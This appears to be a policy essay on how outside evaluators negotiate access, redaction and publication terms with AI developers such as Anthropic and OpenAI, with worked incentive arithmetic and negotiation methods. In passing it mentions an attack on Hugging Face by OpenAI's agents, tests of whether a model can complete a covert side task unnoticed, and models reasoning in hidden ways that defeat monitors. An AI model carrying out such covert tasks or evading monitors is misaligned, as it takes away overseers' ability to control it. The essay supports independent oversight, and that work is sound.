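An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor. Anthropic had revised its report and answered some objections directly, although some of the remaining issues were new. The drop is good evidence that Anthropic took the criticism seriously, but weaker evidence that its private answers were accurate, because a false answer can also convince an evaluator to drop an objection.

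METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. But it acknowledged that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review", and that it often had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith.

### The review of Opus 4.6

Anthropic sent METR a similar report on Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026. METR finished its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) in three weeks, compared with about ten for the pilot. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, and Anthropic shared a draft of its own internal team's critique. METR doesn't mention an assurance checklist or staff interviews in its account of the process, so the review seems to have relied more on written answers than the pilot did, perhaps because there was less time.

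METR dropped or downgraded several objections because of what Anthropic told it in private. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power, and METR first judged the information about this scan significantly inadequate. Anthropic then shared more results and disclosed that the scan had failed for 4% of the tasks. It said people had done a basic check of those tasks and found them no more worrying than the rest. METR then downgraded the issue to a minor one. That was reasonable if the check was sound, but METR does not report examining any of the unscanned tasks itself.

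Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less concerned about the ability itself, but thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report contained undiscovered errors. METR was right to draw both conclusions, and Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the problem.

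After Anthropic revised its report, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. METR (2026) still recommends its review of the original version, and published both so readers can see what changed. Where METR marked an issue as "resolved by private correspondence", readers know that METR objected but often can't judge the answer that resolved the objection.

This kind of review can miss errors, as it did with Anthropic's survey of 16 staff. In March, METR wrote that all five people who first gave worrying answers had changed them after Anthropic followed up. In its May review, after seeing summaries of the follow-up conversations, METR reported that Anthropic had miscounted one of the five.

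### When a false statement does not pay

A developer that cares only about money will not make a false statement if:

> chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false statement

Suppose Heron's owner would gain $50 million by falsely stating that every piece of code goes through review. If the penalty is $15 million, the company comes out $35 million ahead even if it is certain to be caught. If the penalty is $600 million, which is 3% of turnover for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, lying loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds 8.3%.

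These figures assume the company keeps its $50 million gain even after being caught. If it also has to give up the gain, the chance of detection must be 77% with the smaller penalty and 7.7% with the larger one. Taking away the gain, for instance by suspending Heron, therefore matters most where fines are low.

If the penalty is large, the evaluator doesn't have to check every statement. Suppose the company makes 100 statements, one of which is false, and the evaluator checks ten at random against original records. If the check always exposes a false statement, the chance of detection is 10% and the expected penalty is $60 million, so the lie doesn't pay. If the check works only 70% of the time, the expected penalty falls to $42 million, and the evaluator has to check twelve statements to bring it back above $50 million. The company must make all 100 statements before it learns which ones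 the evaluator will check.

The condition doesn't cover honest mistakes, and Anthropic's first answer on training pressure was apparently one. No penalty can deter a company from an error it hasn't noticed, though a penalty for carelessness can encourage it to check more carefully before it answers. The company's incentives may also differ from those of the person who writes the answer. A manager whose bonus depends on releasing Heron by June might take a risk that would be foolish for the company.

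A private evaluator usually can't fine a developer for a false attestation, so the developer may risk little more than embarrassment. The evaluator can ask for a contract that requires the developer to pay a fixed sum to a third party if an attestation is false. If the developer won't agree to pay any amount, the evaluator should rely less on the attestation.

### Employees as a source

Employees can greatly increase the chance of detecting a false statement about training or internal use, because it is often obvious to the people who did the work. Suppose twenty engineers know that some of Heron's code skips review, and each has a 10% chance of saying so in a private interview. If they decide independently, one interview exposes the false statement 10% of the time and five interviews expose it 41% of the time. If fear of losing their jobs cuts each engineer's chance of speaking to 2%, five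 interviews expose it less than 10% of the time. With a single interview, the expected penalty would then be only $12 million if the full penalty is $600 million.

Who chooses the interviewees matters because volunteers may be more comfortable with the company's position than employees who stay silent. METR was therefore right to want permission to contact other employees as well. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews are valuable because employees "help you find your blind spots".

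Von Arx was criticising the programme that OpenAI announced in November 2026, which would place assessors from four outside organisations inside the company. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she thought that only two of the four could talk to employees at all. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for providing statements about what they learn informally. But an employee who wants to report that a manager gave a false answer may not want the company to know about the conversation.

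Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR "employee-like access" and wanted to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Anthropic says its employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Listing only what employees can't share protects secrets while leaving them free to volunteer something the evaluator hadn't thought to ask about.

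Some employees may prefer to use a whistleblowing channel to report concerns. METR was right to ask Anthropic whether anyone had done so, but a lack of reports is only weak evidence that nothing was wrong, because employees may not have known about the problem or may not have trusted the channel. The evaluator could ask the company to tell its staff how to contact the evaluator directly.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

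OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Balesni had helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood's inquiry into the attack.

OpenAI said the three fired employees had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

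Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took as an accusation of leaking. Korbak wrote that the company cited how he had communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

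Wang gave a different account, saying OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said that she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

The Wall Street Journal gives the fullest account. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, whom METR had hired to help analyse the Hugging Face attack. Security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages to write to Greenblatt on the app Signal. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI cited this as a reason for firing them. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. All three deny sharing confidential information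 with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press.

The public evidence does not show whether any of the three researchers passed on confidential information, or what OpenAI thinks they mishandled. It is also unclear whether OpenAI objected to their talking to evaluators at all or only to how they did it. OpenAI says it found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in a public letter, but it has not published its evidence. Messages that have disappeared may make the dispute harder to settle.

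Other employees have to decide whether to talk to evaluators without knowing the answers. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Balesni said some also feared that the company would search their personal phones, CNBC reported. Both men are parties to the dispute, so their reports are not independent evidence of how widespread the fear is. But even a justified dismissal can frighten other employees if they can't tell which conduct led to it. If an evaluator interviews OpenAI's staff and hears no complaints, that should therefore reassure it less than it would have before the dismissals.

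The researchers' letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, urged OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess". OpenAI's leaders said they strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Clear rules would also help the company, because it has real secrets to protect and a vague policy is hard to enforce fairly.

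An evaluator can ask for such rules before it begins. Heron's owner could name the subjects that employees may not discuss and promise not to punish them for anything else they tell the evaluator. The two sides could also agree on a messaging system that sends a sealed copy of every conversation to a third party, who would open it only if the company made a specific accusation. An employee who had followed the rules could then prove it, and the company could prove a leak without searching anyone's personal phone.

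## Settling access, redaction and publication

Clear rules on what employees may tell an evaluator do little for the public if the developer can stop the evaluator from publishing what they say. Suppose an evaluator discovers that one of Heron's reviewers approved a serious flaw without reading the code. The company could have hidden this by withholding the review log, and it could still strike the finding from the report or block the report's publication. A company that gives up one of these powers can often get the same result with another, so an evaluator has to negotiate all of them together.

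### From nondisclosure agreements to a promise of no veto

METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude entirely under nondisclosure terms. It later explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that these projects were informal pilots or research collaborations and should not be called audits.

METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in October 2025, and Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. But METR had access to much more material. According to METR (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted versions of the report and of a draft critique by its stress-testing team. METR also commented on whether Anthropic's redactions were appropriate, which gave readers an outside opinion on the redacted text.

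In spring 2026, Anthropic held a general veto over METR's review of its claims about automated research, but it let METR publish even though METR found the reasoning inadequate. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, so readers needed METR for an outside opinion of that evidence. Even an unused veto can affect a review, because the evaluator knows about it when deciding how bluntly to write.

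METR's pilot with four companies, at about the same time, had a narrower rule. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence went into the public report. METR said the companies had no editorial control. It stated at the top of the public report that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

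Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood first planned to spend two days at OpenAI for their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after future incidents had influenced their drafting and redactions.

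In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI then said assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

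Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. But a right to redact is almost as strong as a veto if "confidential" covers everything an evaluator learns inside the company. Reuters saw one contract that let a company bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without its consent.

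On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its new terms the next day.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Reuters reports that Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can make redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

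METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Its six embedded staff can access roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six have company laptops and that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them.

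Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture are off limits. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. METR can tell readers that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms are much better than a general veto, but the exclusion of model architecture could matter a lot. METR's 2025 review relied on the assumption that the model did not do large amounts of hidden computation between one piece of visible text and the next. A model's architecture largely determines whether it can do this. If Anthropic adopted a design that let a model reason without writing anything down, METR might have to learn about it from Anthropic's own statement or infer it from the model's behaviour. The agreement would work better if it required Anthropic to tell METR about any design change that makes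 a model's reasoning harder to read, without requiring it to explain how the design works.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship.

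Caution is more justified here because a detailed review of a model's knowledge of weapons could help somebody make one. But Anthropic could address that danger by removing the hazardous details, as it can in the higher tiers. The approval right also covers findings that are merely embarrassing.

Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review. SecureBio therefore stands to gain from Anthropic's good opinion while it is writing about the company. Anthropic could reduce this conflict of interest by setting the conditions for these benefits beforehand, such as keeping secrets and meeting deadlines, so that an evaluator's findings can't count against it.

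METR has kept publishing since the announcement. METR lists reviews of two chapters of the August risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own embedded assessments on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four agreements differ considerably.

Apollo will assess its four claims about subversion and publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and detectability. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. Under the terms, which Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo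 can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

The attestation rule has some justification, because an employee may be guessing or repeating a rumour, and a formal statement commits the company in a way that a casual remark does not. But the rule also gives OpenAI some control over an employee's complaint about OpenAI. If a reviewer at the company that owns Heron admits that the team approves code without reading it, the logs may contain no independent proof, and the evaluator then needs the company's help to publish the complaint.

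An evaluator under this rule should ask for the right to publish the exact question it put to the company. Readers learn almost nothing from a statement that the company declined one request, but they can draw an adverse inference if they know, for example, that it would not attest that reviewers read every piece of code.

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which look for behaviour such as deception. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their raw chains of thought. It can also read selected evaluations, safety case documents and many transcripts of earlier runs. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce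 will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

However, Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. This is a serious limitation, because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before the public hears of it. If Transluce found that OpenAI's evaluations worked well on released models and badly on the internal one, it could publish only the finding about released models. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may act on them. OpenAI could protect an unannounced product almost as well with a publication ban that ended when it released the model, or after six months if it never did.

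METR's agreement with OpenAI is much narrower than its agreement with Anthropic. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. There, METR can set its own priorities and sample intermediate versions of the model, records of its behaviour and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. METR's proposal for alignment assessments had asked for a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreement covers less. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

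Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they compute. It will use its own software to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although ITPro reports that Goodfire will also publish its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he is probably right. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps to fix a model is badly placed to judge independently whether the model is safe.

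The table compares three agreements whose publication terms the evaluators or the press have described in some detail.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion | Quality and coverage of alignment evaluations |
| People or time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
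| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can reach | Selected models, training data, results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | An approved list; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
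| Off limits | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | What OpenAI withholds because of infeasibility, security or intellectual property | Whatever OpenAI declines to provide |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Comment on redactions | METR can dispute them publicly | Apollo can explain their effect | Transluce can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
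| Limits on publication | No veto | Attestation or independent proof for what employees say | Nothing about internal-only models |

### Employee-like access and what the contracts provide

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. An ordinary employee can read the company's internal messages and ask almost any colleague a question. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that none of the four organisations has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

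Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor, approves the members of some teams and chooses which staff they may talk to. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The article's description of the terms largely agrees with what the evaluators have published. The article also points out that METR said in October that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

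Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR's agreement with Anthropic at least covers the company's practices. Someone could test a model for months without noticing that the company had skipped a step it had promised to take before using the model.

OpenAI reasonably replies that embedded assessments have no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It plans a second assessment with Transluce in early 2027, which will last about eight weeks, cover more models and include information on how test results influence release decisions. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots as a first step, and rightly, since evaluators had less access a year earlier. But a pilot can't fulfil a promise of employee-like access, and OpenAI could say publicly which parts of that promise it still intends to keep.

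Wider access isn't enough either, because somebody has to read what the company hands over. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a frontier developer, though he would still rather have the six than not. Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of the examiners regulators place inside large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established process. The Hugging Face inquiry supports his point about staffing. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

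The length of access also matters, because a six-week visit only shows an evaluator how a company behaves during that time, when everyone knows the evaluator is there. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It recommends that these cover at least three subjects: how a developer monitors its internal agents, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and whether its models are aligned.

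### Why developers want control

Developers worry most about trade secrets. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI both hope for trillion-dollar valuations when they go public, so a leaked training method could be very expensive.

One safeguard under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. That might prevent leaks, but it would also end private interviews, since few people will report their manager in front of a colleague. Another was to bar evaluators from working inside two developers at the same time. If this applied to whole organisations, a group as small as METR could assess only one developer at a time. A better rule would apply to individuals, with a separate team for each company and a waiting period before anyone moves between teams.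 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

Security is a serious concern too. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes strict controls, such as limiting logins for most services to approved devices and letting researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to see. But METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

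This is a good argument for letting evaluators work on the developer's premises and computers, where the material never has to leave the building, but a weaker one for showing them less. GovAI similarly argues that embedding evaluators allows deeper access under stronger security controls.

A developer may also want to delay publication for security reasons. If an evaluator finds a way past the developer's monitors, publishing it at once could help an attacker, or a model later trained on the report. Software researchers usually give a company time to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. The evaluator should agree to a similar delay, as long as the delay has a fixed end and the evaluator can still tell readers that the flaw exists.

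Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. A company that shares these communications with an outsider may lose that protection and have to hand them to an opponent in court, which is a danger for a company facing lawsuits over its agents' behaviour. Privilege generally doesn't cover the underlying facts, but a company that runs every incident investigation through its lawyers might try to treat the whole file as privileged. The agreement should therefore state that original logs and test results remain available to the evaluator, even if lawyers have reviewed them.

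### How to bargain over a redaction

The overlap between trade secrets and evidence of risk has already led to disputes, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. Although evaluators and developers can't remove that overlap, they can decide how to handle it before either side knows what the evaluator will find.

The evaluator and the company should first list the categories of information the company may remove, such as customer data, privileged advice, training methods, dangerous technical details and unfixed security flaws. "Non-public information" is too broad to be a category, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. The list should also name what the company can never remove, above all the conclusion, the limits on access and the fact that a redaction exists.

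Each redaction should then cover as few words as possible. Suppose an evaluator has written this about Heron:

> On 14 February, reviewers approved 31 pieces of code in four minutes, including one with a serious flaw. The review tool hides everything after line 400 of a file, and the reviewers did not open the rest.

The company asks the evaluator to delete the whole passage, because anyone who knew about line 400 could hide malicious code there. That is a good reason to remove a detail about the tool. It is not a reason to conceal that reviewers spent less than eight seconds on each piece. The evaluator could offer this instead:

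> On one day in February, reviewers approved 31 pieces of code in four minutes, including one with a serious flaw. A fault in the review tool contributed. We will describe the fault on 1 May, or earlier if the company fixes it.

A range can often replace an exact figure in the same way. If the company wants to keep secret how much computing power it used, the evaluator may only need to tell readers that it was less than twice what the previous model used.

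Redactions can mislead readers even when the company applies the rules honestly, because unfavourable findings are often more sensitive than favourable ones. For example, a description of a monitor's weakness could help an attacker. Suppose an evaluator makes ten favourable findings and ten unfavourable ones, and the company properly removes one favourable finding and five unfavourable ones. Nine of the 14 findings left will be favourable, which is almost two thirds, when the true share is half.

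The evaluator should therefore base its conclusion on everything it saw and state whether the removed material affects that conclusion. METR's statement in its four-company report is a good model. Such statements work best when the evaluator includes one in every report, because readers will then notice if it is missing. If an evaluator mentions redactions only when they matter, readers have to guess what its silence means.

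If the two sides still disagree, somebody else should decide. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce can take a dispute to its contact there, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. Transluce describes the committee as independent, and appealing to it is much better than appealing to the manager who wanted the redaction, but its members sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. METR can criticise Anthropic's redactions in public, which may embarrass the company into reconsidering, but readers can't tell who is right without seeing the redacted text.

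A third party with clearance to read the full report could judge whether a redaction is justified. The two sides should choose this person before the work begins, and might pick a retired judge with a technical adviser. The third party could usefully apply final-offer arbitration, which American baseball uses to settle players' salaries. Each side submits its own version of the disputed passage, and the arbitrator must choose one of them. This gives both sides a reason to submit something moderate, because a company that asks to delete everything will probably lose to an evaluator that has removed only the dangerous detail, and an evaluator that refuses to remove anything risks losing too.

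The process also needs a deadline. If the company has two weeks to object and the arbitrator has one more week to decide, the report can appear within a month. Without a deadline, a company can delay a report until the model is out of date and few people still care about the findings.

### A minimum set of clauses

Evaluators should first negotiate the right to describe the contract's terms. Apollo Research calls this a "meta-transparency" right and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of its pilot. An evaluator with this right can warn readers about almost any other weakness in the contract, while one without it may not even be allowed to mention what the company refused. The evaluator should settle this clause before it receives anything confidential, while it can still leave and explain why.

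Evaluators have tried to standardise some of this. Transluce will use AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, to record its working conditions in its final report. METR staff contributed to the standard. In an open letter in September, evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have now signed it, according to Reuters.

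Protection from retaliation is important partly because an evaluator that falls out with a developer may want to keep testing the developer's public models. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that none of the seven major developers it examined offered comprehensive protection for outside researchers. Leading companies' terms of service prohibited much independent safety research, so researchers risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. The contract should therefore also protect the evaluator's access to public models, because that fallback is weaker if the developer can close the evaluator's account.

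The table lists the clauses an evaluator should ask for and what it should tell the public if the developer refuses one.

| Clause | What to say if the developer refuses |
|---|---|
| The evaluator may publish its terms, its requests and the developer's refusals | We declined this work because we could not have told you its limits. |
| A written list of the systems, records and subjects within reach, and of those off limits | We do not know what else exists, so our conclusions cover only what we list here. |
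| Private conversations with any employee who agrees to talk | The company controlled whom we spoke to. The absence of complaints tells you little. |
| Enough time, with an automatic extension if the company delivers material late | We received these records too late to examine them properly. |
| Redaction only in named categories, and never of conclusions | The company could remove anything non-public. The evidence you see may not be typical. |
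| A ruling by a cleared third party on disputed redactions | The company had the last word on these passages, and we disagreed with it. |
| A fixed publication date and no veto | The company could have stopped this report. |
| No dismissal, lawsuit or loss of access because of a finding | The company could have punished us for an unfavourable result. |

An evaluator can still do useful work without some of these clauses if it discloses which ones are missing. A company's veto over publication is harder to make up for, because the company can also block the report that discloses the veto. An evaluator that accepts a veto should at least insist on announcing, before it starts, what it will review and when it expects to finish. The public already knows that SecureBio is reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, so if no review appears, people can ask both organisations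 why.

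## Negotiating with a party that gains from an invalid claim

Good contract terms help an evaluator only if the developer accepts them and then acts on them honestly. Most negotiation advice assumes that both sides want the agreement to work, which is usually true of a developer that would lose heavily from a false safety claim. But a developer that would gain from a false claim may be just as friendly until an honest answer would prevent the release.

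The evaluator often can't tell which of these developers it is dealing with, so before choosing a negotiating method, it should ask whether the method would still work if the developer did not care whether its claim was true.

### Bargaining over interests

Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981), probably the best-known book on negotiation, advises people to look for the interests behind each side's demands. Where those interests conflict, it recommends settling the matter by objective criteria, such as a market price or a scientific standard.

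Asking for the reason behind a party's position works well in many disputes about access. Suppose Heron's owner refuses to hand over its review logs. When the evaluator asks why, the company explains that the logs contain customers' names. The evaluator only wants to know whether somebody reviewed each piece of code, so the company can replace the names with numbers and share the logs.

But if the company's real reason for withholding the logs is that they show unreviewed code, it wants to keep the evaluator from finding out, and no arrangement can satisfy both sides. The company won't admit this. Once the names are removed, it will object that the logs are a security risk, and then that its staff are too busy. The evaluator can limit these shifting objections by asking at the start for a complete list, along with a promise to deliver the logs once the evaluator has met every objection on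 it.

Objective criteria have a similar weakness, because there are usually several respectable ones and the developer may know which it would pass. Heron's owner could sincerely describe 3,000 announced trials as a recognised statistical standard. Criteria protect the evaluator much better if the two sides choose them before anyone knows the results.

In *Getting to Yes*, Fisher and Ury advise negotiators to check factual claims instead of trusting them, and to strengthen their fallback, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". They argue mainly from examples, so the book is more useful as a source of techniques than as evidence of how often the techniques succeed against a dishonest opponent.

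### Joint fact-finding

In joint fact-finding, the two sides choose the questions, the experts and the methods together. People often use it in environmental disputes, where each side would otherwise hire its own scientist and dismiss the other's. It works best when the experts can collect the facts themselves, for example by taking samples from a river.

In frontier AI, the developer usually supplies the samples. METR and Redwood's inquiry at OpenAI came close to joint fact-finding, but the investigators had to point out gaps in the data OpenAI gave them. A developer that wanted to mislead them might have left gaps that were harder to see.

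The method is still a good choice after an accident if the developer also wants to know the cause. An evaluator who isn't sure of that should collect the records directly from the developer's systems.

### Adversarial collaboration

Scientists who disagree can design an experiment together and ask a neutral colleague to run it. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) called this "adversarial collaboration" and set out a protocol for it. The paper presented the method as new, but *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Edwin Locke had worked in a similar way with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

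The dispute concerned Linda, an imaginary woman who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. When one group of people estimates how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and another group estimates how many are "bank tellers and feminists", the second group's average is higher. Both averages can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Daniel Kahneman thought people were judging by how closely Linda resembled their picture of each group. Ralph Hertwig thought some of them had misread "and", since "friends and colleagues" can include friends who aren't colleagues. He predicted that the clearer phrase "and are" would eliminate the mistake, and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't.

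Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. In the first experiment, people estimated about 25 bank tellers but about 40 feminist bank tellers, whether the wording was "and" or "and are", as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig suspected that a distracting extra question about schoolteachers had affected the answers, so the second experiment left it out. The average estimates were then 21 for bank tellers and, for feminist bank tellers, 30 with "and" and 22 with "and are", as Hertwig had predicted. Kahneman proposed a third experiment with several extra questions, and people made the mistake again with both phrases.

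Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed in part, but Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes avoid the mistake. In a later replication with 1,032 participants, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) found no support for the ambiguity explanation. They again found the mistake with Linda, but not with James, the other imaginary person in the original study. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, which tracks attempts to repeat the study, lists the outcome as "mixed".

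Some parts of the protocol would work even with a party that didn't care about the truth. Each side tells the arbiter beforehand which results would change its mind, so it can't reinterpret them later. The arbiter controls the data and can publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate. Each side may propose only one further experiment, so the loser can't keep asking for new ones.

Other parts of adversarial collaboration require some good faith. Kahneman and Hertwig both wanted an informative experiment, and neither could prevent Mellers, their arbiter, from recruiting students. An AI developer could propose a test it knows to be useless, or deny the arbiter access to the model.

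The method could settle whether Heron's reviewers look harder when they expect a test. The company predicts that they will miss the same share of planted flaws either way, and the evaluator predicts that they will miss more when nobody has warned them. Before the trial, the company must say how large a difference would make it withdraw its claim. If it can't name one, the evaluator learns that the company hasn't committed to accepting any result as grounds for withdrawal. In the trial, an arbiter with direct access to the code queue plants 1,500 flaws with a warning to reviewers and 1,500 without.

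### Negotiated rulemaking

American regulators have tried something similar on a larger scale, called negotiated rulemaking. A federal agency normally publishes a proposed regulation, invites comments and then issues a final version. In negotiated rulemaking, the agency first brings together companies, campaign groups and other affected parties to draft the proposal by consensus. Supporters expected this to save time and prevent lawsuits.

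Coglianese (1997) checked both claims in *Assessing Consensus*. Agencies had completed only 35 negotiated rules by the end of 1996, fewer than one in a thousand final rules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued 12 of them, which took an average of 2.8 years, compared with about 3.0 years for its other substantial rules. This small advantage disappeared when Coglianese added three negotiated rules that the EPA had not yet finished.

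The results on lawsuits were worse. A government review had reported that people challenged 80% of the EPA's ordinary rules in court but only 20% of its negotiated ones. Coglianese found that the 80% figure came from speeches and wasn't based on any analysis. According to court records, the real share was 26% for all EPA rules from 1987 to 1991, and 35% for significant rules under two major laws. Opponents had challenged at least six of the 12 negotiated rules.

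Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits, because six or more challenges would happen about 21% of the time if the true challenge rate were 35%. But if the rate were 20%, as the government review had reported, that many challenges would happen only about 2% of the time, so the evidence counts strongly against the original promise.

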